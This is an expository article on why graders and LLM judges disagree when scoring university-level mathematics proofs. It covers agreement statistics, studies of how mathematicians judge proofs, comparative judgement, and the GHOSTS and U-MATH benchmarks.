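# Subjectivity and inconsistency in grading university-level mathematics benchmarks

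## How open-ended mathematics is graded and how agreement is measured

Mathematics benchmarks are sets of problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems do mathematics. Early benchmarks asked mostly for a number or a formula, which a short program could compare with the right answer. Many newer ones, at university and research level, ask for a proof or some other free-form answer, which a mathematician or a second language model has to read and grade. Two graders often give the same proof different grades, and because a benchmark score is an average of such grades, their disagreement affects the score.

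The *solver* is the AI system that writes a solution. A *grader* is a human who grades the solution, and a *judge* is a language model that grades it. To evaluate a judge, researchers compare its grades with a human grade, called the *expert grade*, which they treat as correct by convention, even though experts sometimes misgrade proofs too.

### Checking an answer and grading a proof

Checking a final answer takes little mathematics. The checker finds the answer in the solution and decides whether it equals the known one. Any difficulty comes from format and notation. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "all real numbers except −4" and (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), which are the same answer. The paper used a judge built on Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare answers. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions to problems at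 the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world contest for school students. A judge of this kind doesn't have to assess the reasoning. The answer-checking prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) instructs the judge to look only at the result and ignore the steps.

A solver can therefore earn full credit for a guess, for example by working out a few small cases, spotting a pattern and stating the formula. Luong and colleagues note that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. Many olympiad problems also have no short answer.

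Whoever grades a proof has to decide whether each step follows and how much credit to deduct for a bad or missing step. Two common aids are a *reference solution*, which is a correct solution that the grader or judge can compare with the one under review, and a *rubric*, which is a set of written rules about what earns or loses credit on the problem. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Ma and colleagues give the judge both in its prompt, along with the problem, the proof and a warning that the reference solution is not necessarily the only valid one. The rubric runs from 0 to 7 and lists checkpoints, deductions and things that earn nothing. The warning is useful because Luong and colleagues found that their own proof judge, which also had a reference solution, was sometimes too harsh on correct solutions that took an unusual route.

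Grading scales vary, and the simplest is pass or fail. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, uses a scale from 0 to 3, for no, minor, major or full progress. The olympiad scale runs from 0 to 7, and Luong and colleagues define four of its scores: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for nothing of use. Their graders may also give the integers in between. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, allows six scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1), and a proof needs at least 0.9 to pass. A proof with one flaw earns 0.9 instead of 0.75 only if the flaw is an oversight, such as a fact left unexplained, and not a logical error. Whether a proof passes can therefore depend on whether the grader considers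 the same gap an oversight or a logical error.

Researchers also choose the pass mark. Luong and colleagues classify human grades of 4, 5 and 6 out of 7 as "almost correct". *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) uses the same 1,000 graded solutions but sets the pass mark at 6, so a 4 fails.

### Why a written proof leaves room for judgement

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, one of the form A and one of the form "A implies B". Checking such a list is mechanical and requires no judgment from the reader, and proof assistants such as Lean do it by computer. But Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article written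 strictly in this way.

Mathematicians' written proofs come closer to the practical definition in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022): "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader". If the reader asks why a step holds, the writer can explain it, then explain the explanation, and in principle continue down to the axioms. In practice, the writer stops where they expect the reader to stop asking. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) treats these omissions as necessary and filled in by shared understanding. The omissions also make proofs harder to grade. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a reader who takes in the whole text at once can easily overlook a real gap among the harmless ones.

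So a grader has to settle who the educated reader is. Take the theorem that every group of order *p*² is abelian, where *p* is a prime number. A group is a set with a multiplication that is associative and has an identity and inverses. Its order is the number of its elements, and it is abelian if *ab* = *ba* for all of them. The centre Z(G) of a group G consists of the elements that commute with everything in G. The quotient G/Z(G) is the smaller group that results from treating two elements as the same when they differ only by a factor from the centre. A group is cyclic if the powers of a single element run through all of it, and a *p*-group is a group whose order is a power of *p*. Here is a solution:

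> Let G have order *p*². The centre of a *p*-group is nontrivial, so Z(G) has order *p* or *p*². If the order is *p*², then G = Z(G) and G is abelian. If the order is *p*, then G/Z(G) has order *p* and so is cyclic. But G is abelian whenever G/Z(G) is cyclic.

Every sentence is true. The solution cites two standard facts without proof: that the centre is nontrivial, and that a cyclic G/Z(G) forces G to be abelian. (It also uses Lagrange's theorem, that the order of a subgroup divides the order of the group, without naming it. Hardly anyone will mind.)

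In a first algebra course, proving those two facts may be the whole exercise. Without them, the proof only observes that *p*² has few divisors. The missing arguments are short. To see that the centre has more than one element, one splits G into conjugacy classes. The prime *p* divides the order of G and the size of every class outside the centre, so it also divides the order of Z(G). For the other fact, if the class of *g* generates G/Z(G), then every element of G is a power of *g* times a central element, and any two such products commute. A grader who wanted to see these arguments could reasonably give 3 out of 7 to a proof that omits them, but would give it 7 if the lecturer had proved both facts the week before.

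On a qualifying exam, which doctoral students take before they start research, most graders would let the examinee assume both facts and give 7. A grader who expected at least a sketch of the cyclic quotient argument might give 6. The referee of a research paper would find nothing wrong but would probably ask the author to cut the proof, because every reader of the journal knows the theorem. These examples are invented, but each judgment is defensible.

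A written rubric narrows the grader's choice but doesn't remove it. For a full grade, Gonzalez and colleagues require proof of all statements "that are not common knowledge", but the grader has to decide which statements those are. The solution earns 1.0 if the grader considers the two facts common knowledge, and 0.9 or less if not, because it leaves them unexplained.

### Three sources of disagreement

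The group-theory proof illustrates a *difference of standard*: two graders see the same gap and weigh it differently.

Suppose the solver had instead written that G/Z(G) is *abelian*, and that G is therefore abelian. This inference is false. The symmetries of a square form a group of order 8 whose centre has order 2, so the quotient has order 4 = 2² and is abelian by the theorem in question. Yet the group is not abelian, since a reflection followed by a quarter turn differs from the same turn followed by the reflection. A grader who knows the argument and sees it reach a true conclusion may not notice the wrong word. If another grader catches it, the disagreement comes from a *missed error*. Showing the lenient grader the square example is a simple way to distinguish this from a difference of standard. A grader who missed the error will usually change the grade, while one who saw it and thought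 it trivial will not.

The third source is *random variation*: the same grader or judge gives the same solution different grades on different occasions. This is easy to measure in judges because they can be run again. Grayzel ran three inexpensive judges four times each on the same 200 solutions. For the two less consistent judges, the share of pass-or-fail verdicts that matched the human's had a standard deviation of about two percentage points between runs, and one judge's share ranged from 0.83 to 0.88. Some of this variation came from randomness in how language models produce text, and some may have come from the service that hosted the models, which sent requests to a changing pool of providers. Measuring random variation in a person requires a second grade, given after the person has had time to forget the first.

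Different sources of disagreement need different remedies. Averaging several runs of a judge reduces random variation, but it does not fix an error that the judge misses every time or a standard that differs from the expert's. One set of grades from each reader is not enough to identify the source of a disagreement. Graders also need repeated grades, written comments, or a conversation with each other.

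### Measures of agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of solutions to which two graders give the same grade. On scales with several steps, researchers often also report the share on which the grades differ by at most one point. Both figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Schmitt and colleagues report exact agreement of 56.2% on their scale from 0 to 3, and agreement within one point of 89.6%. Two graders choosing uniformly at random among the four grades would agree exactly 25% of the time and within one point 62.5% of the time, so the 89.6% is less impressive than it looks.

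*Cohen's kappa* has such a baseline built in:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the exact agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both graders kept their own pass and fail rates but assigned grades at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose that two graders, A and B, read 100 proofs. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90%. But each of them passes 90 proofs and fails 10, so chance alone would have them both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the proofs and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. That makes 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through the same counts among others, and three of their cases share an agreement of 90%:

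| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Exact agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Statisticians have called it a paradox that kappa can be so low when agreement is so high. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's own B-statistic instead, which stays close to 0.9 in all three rows. That seems the wrong choice for proofs, because the graders in the bottom row never agreed that a proof was bad, and readers usually want to know whether graders can recognise a bad proof. Reporting agreement on passes and fails separately, an older suggestion that they also describe, is more informative. In the top row, grader A passed 90 proofs and B confirmed 85 of them (94%), while A failed 10 and B confirmed 5 (50%).

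Kappa also gives no credit for assigning every solution the same grade. In Grayzel's sample of 200 solutions, the human graders had failed most, so a judge that failed every solution without reading it would agree with them 71.5% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The best real judge in the same comparison agreed with them 87.5% of the time and had a kappa of 0.72. People often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", after a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, but those cut-offs were a matter of opinion.

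Plain kappa treats a 6 against a 7 as just as bad as a 0 against a 7. *Weighted kappa* repairs that:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of solutions to which one grader gives grade *i* and the other gives grade *j*, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is a penalty. The penalty is 0 when the grades match and is otherwise usually the distance between them or the square of that distance. With squared distances, the penalty for 0 against 7 is 49 times the penalty for 6 against 7. The penalty does not depend on the pass mark, so it is the same for 5 against 6 as for 1 against 2, even where 6 is a pass and 5 is not.

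For numerical grades there is also the *intraclass correlation*. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it for medical measurements, and it carries over to grading without change. One writes the grade that grader *j* gives to solution *i* as a sum:

xᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + vᵢⱼ

The overall mean is μ. The term rᵢ is how far the true quality of the solution lies above or below that mean, cⱼ is the grader's habitual generosity or severity, and vᵢⱼ is everything else, which the authors call noise. If σ² stands for the variance of each term, there are two versions of the coefficient:

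absolute agreement = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ_c² + σᵥ²)

consistency = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σᵥ²)

With variances of 4 for quality, 1 for grader severity and 1 for noise, absolute agreement is 0.67 and consistency is 0.80. The difference is a sign that some graders are stricter overall than others. Liljequist and colleagues interpret nearly equal values as a sign that systematic bias is absent or small.

The severity term covers only strictness that applies equally to every solution. Graders who are strict on algebra but lenient on analysis add to the noise, as do graders who miss errors, so "noise" here includes much more than random variation. The coefficient also depends on how much the solutions differ in quality. If the variance in quality falls from 4 to 1 and the graders stay the same, absolute agreement falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

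When one of the two columns is the expert grade, the direction of the disagreement also matters. *Bias* is the average of the judge's score minus the expert's, so a positive bias means that the judge grades too generously on average. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the difference, ignoring its sign. A judge that gives 0.25 too much to half the solutions and 0.25 too little to the other half has a bias of 0 and a mean absolute error of 0.25. The scale can make some error unavoidable. Luong and colleagues let judges answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7 while the experts could use every integer, and they calculate that even a perfect judge would have an error of 3.9% of the scale.

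For pass-or-fail decisions, the corresponding measures are the *leniency rate*, which is the share of expert-failed solutions that the judge passes, and the *harshness rate*, which is the share of expert-passed solutions that the judge fails. If grader A in the example of the 100 proofs is the expert and B is the judge, B passes 5 of the 10 proofs that A failed, a leniency rate of 50%, and fails 5 of the 90 that A passed, a harshness rate of under 6%. B therefore agrees with A on 90% of the proofs and has no bias in its pass rate, even though it passes half of the proofs that A failed.

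The leniency rate, the share of human-failed proofs that a judge passes, is easy to confuse with the share of the judge's passes that are wrong. Grayzel's strictest rule passes a proof only if three judges all pass it, and roughly one in seven of its passes went to a proof that the human graders had failed. The published figures imply about 45 such proofs out of the 659 that the humans failed, a leniency rate of 7%. The one-in-seven figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a proof that passed.

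All four measures charge every difference to the judge, including those in which the judge found a mistake that the expert had missed.

### Whole systems and single solutions

Everything so far concerns *item-level* agreement, agreement on single solutions. Benchmark authors often report *system-level* agreement, for which they first average the grades of each solver and then ask whether the judge's averages track the expert's. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the paired averages lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The two levels can come apart completely. In this invented example three solvers attempt four problems each, and every cell gives the expert's verdict followed by the judge's, with P for pass and F for fail:

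| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Expert's pass rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | P / F | F / P | F / F | F / F | 25% | 25% |
| Y | P / P | P / F | F / P | F / F | 50% | 50% |
| Z | P / F | P / P | P / P | F / P | 75% | 75% |

The judge and the expert give each solver the same average, so the system-level correlation is 1. But they agree on six of the twelve individual proofs. Each passes half the proofs, so chance agreement is also one half, and kappa is 0. For every good proof the judge fails, it passes a bad one by the same solver, so these errors cancel out in the averages.

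Real figures are less extreme but show the same pattern. Luong and colleagues compared their proof judge with human experts on 14 publicly available AI systems and found correlations of 0.96 on a basic set of 30 problems and 0.93 on an advanced set of 30. In a separate test, models sorted individual solutions into four classes of roughly equal size. The best model chose the right class 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

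The paper offers two explanations. First, averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors on individual proofs (if the errors are independent, their effect on the average shrinks by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30). Second, the judge in the system-level comparison had reference solutions and grading guidelines, while the models in the other test were given only the problem and the proof. Because both conditions changed at once, these results don't show how much each contributed. The wide spread in the systems' scores also helped. The experts' averages on the basic problems ranged from 11.9% to over 80%, and a judge has to be quite bad to misorder systems that far apart.

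*SciEx* (2024), an older study of university exams, gives a cleaner comparison between whole-exam and single-question agreement because it measures both on the same answers. The best correlation between a judge and the expert graders was 0.948 for whole exams and around 0.7 for single questions.

A judge can have a high system-level correlation with an expert and still get the averages wrong. If it scored every solution one point below the expert, the correlation would still be 1. Such a judge could rank solvers, but it could not establish what share of the problems a solver had solved or whether a given proof holds. Luong and colleagues based all their main results for proofs on human grades, and they recommend the judge as a supplement to human checking wherever the accuracy of a single grade matters.

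## How mathematicians differ when they grade proofs by students and colleagues

Graders disagreed long before AI benchmarks existed. In 1912 two American researchers, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott, had teachers mark the same English examination scripts, and the marks varied widely. In 1913 they had many teachers mark a single geometry paper. The marks again varied widely, according to Meadows and Billington, who reviewed the research on marking. In *On the Reliability of Examination Markings* (1922), a letter to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, a reader complained that a group of teachers had given one mathematics paper marks ranging from 28 to 92. The letter doesn't name the study, but it was most likely Starch and Elliott's.

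A range like that depends only on the two most extreme markers and tends to grow with the number of markers, so it is a poor measure of how far apart two typical teachers were. It also doesn't show why they differed. Starch looked for reasons in another 1913 study, of college English instructors. According to *What We Know About Grading*, he found that differences between schools' standards had no influence and that differences between individual teachers' standards had some. He also considered how teachers weighted the different elements of a paper. Two geometry teachers can be equally strict on average and still disagree about a script if one gives most of the credit for the construction and the other for the argument.

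### Professors who mark the same proofs

Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, used far fewer graders but interviewed them about their marks. Four professors gave each of six proofs a mark out of 10. The proofs were of elementary theorems and were written by undergraduates in discrete mathematics or geometry courses. In a second interview, the professors read each other's marks and comments on three of the proofs, evaluated those three again, and then scored a seventh.

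On five of the seven proofs, the highest and lowest of the four professors' scores differed by at least 3 points. With a gap that large, two professors picked at random would differ by at least 1.5 points on average.

The professors agreed that a well-written proof is logically correct, clear and fluent, and demonstrates understanding. They also agreed that notation, layout and grammar should count for little in the score. Their scores differed anyway, because it is hard to judge how serious an error is and what the student was thinking when they made it. For example, a student might write "abelian" where the argument needs "cyclic", as in the false proof about groups of order *p*² above. One grader may assume a slip of the pen and deduct a point, while another may assume that the student believes the false statement and deduct five. Both have seen the error, but the script alone may not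 show what the student was thinking.

### A gap that everyone noticed

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, recorded eight mathematicians thinking aloud as they judged eight number theory arguments, one at a time. The participants were active researchers at a regional university in the southern United States, and none specialised in number theory. Weber introduced the first four arguments as the work of undergraduates in a transition-to-proof course and the other four as papers that a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Most participants ran out of time before the last two.

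| Argument | Supposed author | Valid | Invalid | No firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Student | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| b | Student | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| c | Student | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| d | Student | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| e | Mathematician | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| f | Mathematician | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| g | Mathematician | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| h | Mathematician | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the table shows agreement. Weber deliberately wrote argument f to be invalid, and all eight mathematicians rejected it. It relies on the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same, which is false for 9 and 21. Only one participant voted against argument b, objecting to the awkward presentation of its first three lines.

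The mathematicians disagreed about argument c, a student's attempt to prove that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*. The student writes *n*² as 3*x*, so that *n* · *n* = 3*x*, and concludes that 3 divides *n*. That last step needs the theorem that a prime which divides a product must divide one of the factors, and the student doesn't mention it. All eight mathematicians noticed that this theorem would fill the gap, but five still called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one said that it depended on what the student knew.

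All the participants had read the mathematics correctly, but they lacked information about the course. One participant reasoned that no lecturer would set such an exercise to a class that already had the theorem about primes, so the student wasn't entitled to use it and the proof would not get full credit. The undecided participant would have accepted the proof from Weber but wasn't sure about accepting it from a student. The disagreement was almost entirely about which standard to apply, and a single line stating which theorems the student could assume might have removed most of it.

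Weber's recordings also show how a competent reader could miss an error. The participants read 225 assertions that they could reasonably have questioned, and they accepted 122 of them at once without comment. They accepted another 77 after some hesitation, but constructed a proper sub-proof for only 15 of those. For 33 they found an informal argument, and for 19 they relied on examples, in two cases on just one example. One participant accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even *a* after trying only *a* = 2, which gives 10. The claim is true, but *a* = 2 also fits the false claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 10 on division by 16 for every even *a*, which fails at *a* = 4.

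Weber had only eight readers, too few to show much about which mathematicians accept which gaps. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a single purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, partly because applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

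Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it. That makes sense, since someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a particular step, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find a fault. The mathematicians who accepted the argument may therefore have missed something. To test this, Inglis and colleagues showed them a reason other mathematicians had given for calling the argument invalid, but most did not change their verdict. This suggests a difference in standards more than missed errors, although some may have been reluctant to take back an answer they had just given. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

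### The effect of the presumed author

Weber used different texts for the student and journal arguments, so his verdicts can't show what difference the author makes. Miller, Infante and Weber (2018), in *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs*, presented the same text as the work of two different authors. They interviewed nine mathematicians at a university in the eastern United States about three propositions suitable for an introductory proof course. One is that there are 100 consecutive integers with no prime among them. The proof takes the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, where 101! is the product of all the integers from 1 to 101. Each *j* from 2 to 101 divides both 101! and itself, so it divides 101! + *j*.

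For each proposition, the researchers prepared a complete proof and a shorter one that left out some details, such as the definition of a new variable. The mathematicians first read the three short proofs as if a colleague had presented them in a lecture, and said whether they were correct and suitable for teaching. They then read the same short proofs as a student's work, alongside the complete versions, and gave each a score out of 10.

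Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, went back to the interviews to see what the mathematicians said about context. Most had accepted the short proofs when they were supposedly by a colleague and were more critical when they were supposedly by a student. Five said explicitly that the gaps were not much of a problem in a lecture, and some liked them because they gave the students something to work out. One admitted to initially assuming that a colleague's proof was correct.

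Two graders can agree that a proof is correct and still give it different scores. All nine could follow the short proofs and judge their validity, so the scores depended mainly on how many points to deduct for an omission, and the participants' reasons varied a good deal. One would give full credit to both versions of the proof about consecutive integers, unless the course was meant to teach notation. Another would accept the short version from a student in real analysis, a more advanced course, but found it less convincing from a beginner. A third gave a short proof full marks as an exam answer but said that the same gaps might be a problem in homework. One professor might take off about 10% for a correct, well-presented proof that could have been more elegant.

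The study's design probably exaggerates how much it matters who wrote a proof. Every participant saw the colleague's version first and the student's second, and the interviewer then asked whether the new information changed their view, a question that tends to prompt a yes. The questions also changed, from whether the colleague's proof would work in a lecture to how many points the student's deserved. A cleaner experiment would give each proof to two randomly chosen groups, tell one that a student wrote it and the other that a colleague did, and ask both for a score.

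The mathematicians in Weber's 2008 study described a similar difference, though they were only reporting their own behaviour. Six of the eight said that they would not check a student's proof in the same way as a mathematician's. Three of them would hold students to stricter standards. Four said that they were quicker to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it, but would work hard to make sense of the same step from a colleague. This affects which errors they find, because they may explain away a colleague's real mistake or reject a student's correct step that looks odd.

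Mathematicians are sometimes more lenient with students. Davies and colleagues cite interviews by Lew and Mejía-Ramos (2020) in which mathematicians expected more rigour from textbook proofs than from proofs by students or on a blackboard. Some of the nine professors also gave beginners extra leeway. Adjusting such grades by a fixed amount based on who wrote the proof would not put them on a common scale. An AI solver is neither a student nor a colleague, so benchmark designers need to tell graders which of the two standards to apply, or each grader will choose one.

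### Evidence that mathematicians agree

Many writers on mathematics have held that mathematicians hardly ever disagree about proofs. *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* (Weber, 2015) collects several examples. The philosopher Jody Azzouni tried to explain why mathematicians agree so well on whether a proof establishes its theorem. Annie and John Selden, who study how people learn to prove things, marvelled at "the unusual degree of agreement about the correctness of arguments". The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota held that a sequence of steps is either a proof or gibberish.

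Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about an argument that relied on a computer and one that relied on a picture, but there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. They considered the two disputed arguments atypical and knew that many of their colleagues might judge them differently.

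Weber (2015) explained why mathematicians disagree about proofs by describing "proof" as a cluster of properties that usually occur together, with no single defining property. A proof typically has six properties: it convinces, a human can survey it, it proceeds by deduction from known facts, a reader can fill in its gaps, it uses an accepted notation, and other mathematicians have approved it. Mathematicians agree that an argument with all of these properties is a proof, but they disagree about arguments with only some of them. One of his examples, published in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, proves a formula for π by giving a Mathematica command that evaluates the sum. The reader can't check the intermediate steps and has to trust the program.

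On this view, the experiments that found disagreement might just have used peculiar arguments. The pictures and the computer proofs were peculiar, but argument c is five lines of elementary algebra with a common theorem left out, and a purported proof in undergraduate calculus isn't unusual either. Inglis and colleagues' result refutes the claim that mathematicians *always* agree, but it can't show how often they disagree, because one argument is not a sample of the proofs that mathematicians read.

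The surveys that found agreement also gave participants an easier task than grading. In a survey of 108 mathematicians that Weber presented in 2015, he told participants not to focus on correctness. They could assume that each statement was true and each calculation was right, and he told them where each proof had been published. This suited his purpose of learning what kinds of reasoning mathematicians accept, but it meant that participants couldn't miss an error and had a reason to trust the author. Agreement under those conditions means that mathematicians accept the same standard methods of inference, but not that they would find the same mistakes or deduct the same number of points for a missing step.

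So there is a strong case that mathematicians agree about complete proofs by ordinary methods, and Weber's 2008 results suggest that they also agree about plainly broken ones. The case is weaker for proofs in between, which students often write. As Weber himself pointed out, students make many errors and are still learning what readers expect, so the properties in the cluster need not occur together in their work, and nearly every student proof will lack some of them.

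### Comparative judgement

If graders disagree mostly about how strict to be, one remedy is to stop asking them for marks. In *comparative judgement*, a grader reads two scripts and says only which is better. Many graders do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each script. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each script *i* a number θᵢ and assumes that

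P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The odds that *i* beats *j* are e^(θᵢ − θⱼ), so only the difference between the two scores matters. Two scripts with equal scores each win half the time, and a script that is one unit ahead wins about 73% of the time. A computer finds the scores that make the graders' actual choices most probable.

Suppose graders prefer script A to script B in 8 comparisons out of 10, and B to C in 7 out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C. The model multiplies them to get odds of 28 to 3 for A over C, a probability of about 90%, even if nobody has compared A with C. Graders therefore don't have to compare every pair, which for 100 scripts would mean 4,950 comparisons.

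The gain is easy to see in the formula for numerical grades given earlier, where the grade that grader *j* gives to solution *i* is xᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + vᵢⱼ. When the same grader compares solutions *i* and *k*, the difference is

xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ = (rᵢ − rₖ) + (vᵢⱼ − vₖⱼ)

The term cⱼ, the grader's habitual severity, has disappeared, so a harsh professor and a generous one can make the same choice. But the remaining terms include the grader's particular tastes, and a professor who minds a missing definition may still choose a different script from one who minds a clumsy calculation.

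Studies that applied the method to proofs have found high agreement. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of one proposition by how well they explained it, and describe the agreement as extremely high. Davies, Miller and Infante report high reliability for another study, in which mathematicians compared students' texts.

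By contrast, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, by Inglis and Aberdein, found that mathematicians who rated a single proof disagreed widely about its beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. According to *As Thurston Says*, 112 mathematicians rated on a five-point scale how well each of twenty adjectives described the proof. Their answers fell into three groups, which were not significantly related to field or career stage. Comparison may well be easier than rating, but these studies don't prove it, because they differed in the qualities assessed as well as the method.

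High reliability also doesn't mean that any two graders would make the same choices. A common way to measure it is to split the graders into two groups at random, fit a separate scale to each group's choices, and correlate the two sets of scores. Each scale pools the opinions of many people, and pooling hides individual disagreement. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the size of this effect for ordinary marks. If the marks of two single graders correlate at *r*, the averages of two groups of *k* graders should correlate at

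*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.3 and 19 graders in each group, the result is 0.89. A benchmark with only one or two graders per solution gets little of this benefit.

It is also hard to know what the graders were comparing, since they give no reasons. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, had mathematicians compare short summaries of a proof and found that they most valued references to the method of proof and the key mathematical objects. The resulting scores reflected how well the writers understood that proof but were unrelated to more general measures of mathematical performance. Davies left open, among other questions, how the judges reach their decisions.

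For a benchmark, the biggest limitation is that the scale has no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a set of proofs that are all wrong can produce the same scores as a set that are all right. Researchers can add a few proofs whose correctness they know and see where they fall on the scale, but this works only if the graders consistently rank correct proofs above incorrect ones. A grader who values clarity may prefer an elegant proof with a fatal error to a clumsy one that works, and then no cut-off on the scale separates the correct proofs from the incorrect ones. If every grader misses the same error, their choices will agree more than if only some of them had noticed it.

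## GHOSTS and U-MATH: expert ratings and checked final answers

GHOSTS and U-MATH are two early benchmarks of university mathematics. Mathematicians read and rated every answer for GHOSTS in 2023, whereas U-MATH, in 2024, used a language model to compare each solver's final answer with a known one.

### GHOSTS: one expert per answer

In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) collected 709 prompts, including exercises from graduate textbooks, proofs with deliberate gaps, olympiad problems and integrals. They gave all the prompts to two January 2023 versions of ChatGPT, and 170 of them to GPT-4. The graders were co-authors whose qualifications ranged from a master's degree to a professorship, and the senior ones graded the answers to the harder prompts.

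The raters graded each answer from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the solver had misunderstood the question, and a 5 that the answer was completely correct. The guidelines gave arithmetic examples of the other grades. The prime divisors of 111 are 3 and 37, so "8 and 6" earned a 2 (entirely wrong) and "3 and 6" a 3 (partly correct). The prime divisors of 222 are 2, 3 and 37, so "3 and 37" earned a 4 (mostly correct). It is harder to say when a proof is mostly correct, because if it omits one of three cases, as "3 and 37" omits one of three primes, the missing case may be the only difficult one.

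Every rating from 2 to 4 also needed at least one error code. There were codes for missing information, a few wrong or vague statements, many wrong or vague statements, wrong computations, and violations of the problem's rules. Faulty logic had five codes: setting out to prove something irrelevant, a missing step, an overlooked edge case, an unsupported inference, and circular reasoning. One exercise was to prove that if two sets are compact, so is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. ChatGPT called the statement false and offered a counterexample in which the sums form a square, which is compact because it is a closed and bounded set in the plane. The grader gave the answer a 2, with codes for many wrong statements, a missing step and an unsupported inference.

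Codes like these show whether two graders noticed the same flaw, so they could help separate differences in grading standards from missed errors. But GHOSTS had only one rating per answer, with 1,636 ratings for 1,636 answers. Of those answers, 733 came from each of the two versions of ChatGPT, counting 24 reworded prompts, and 170 came from GPT-4.

As a check, a second grader reviewed fewer than ten random ratings from each dataset and asked the first to reconsider any that seemed wrong. This could catch blunders but not measure how often graders agree, because the second grader saw the first one's ratings and the samples were tiny. Even if two graders agreed on 8 of 9 answers, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement would run from about 52% to nearly 100%.

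The paper found that the two versions of ChatGPT had almost the same average rating, 3.20 and 3.29, and received about the same number of 4s, but fewer than half of those 4s were for the same prompts. The new version may have been better at some problems and worse at others. The difference may also reflect random variation in the models' answers or in the grading. With only one answer per version and one rating per answer, nobody can separate these causes.

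GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on 170 GHOSTS prompts, which left little room for stronger solvers to score higher. Later proof benchmarks kept the experts but gave them more detailed rubrics, and also began to test LLM judges. Gonzalez and colleagues did both for QEDBench, in ten subjects from analysis to graph theory. *LemmaBench* (2026), which draws its problems from new research papers, uses an LLM judge for routine grading, and mathematicians check its reliability. More reviewers and examples are planned for that check.

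### U-MATH: every part must be right

Writing the GHOSTS prompts and rating the answers took several hundred hours of expert time. In *U-MATH*, Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) avoided most of that work by grading only final answers. Their 1,100 problems come from American university courses in six subjects, mostly calculus, and about a fifth include a picture. They removed multiple-choice questions and problems that need a calculator, then kept those that five small language models got wrong most often. Experts checked the remaining problems and their reference answers.

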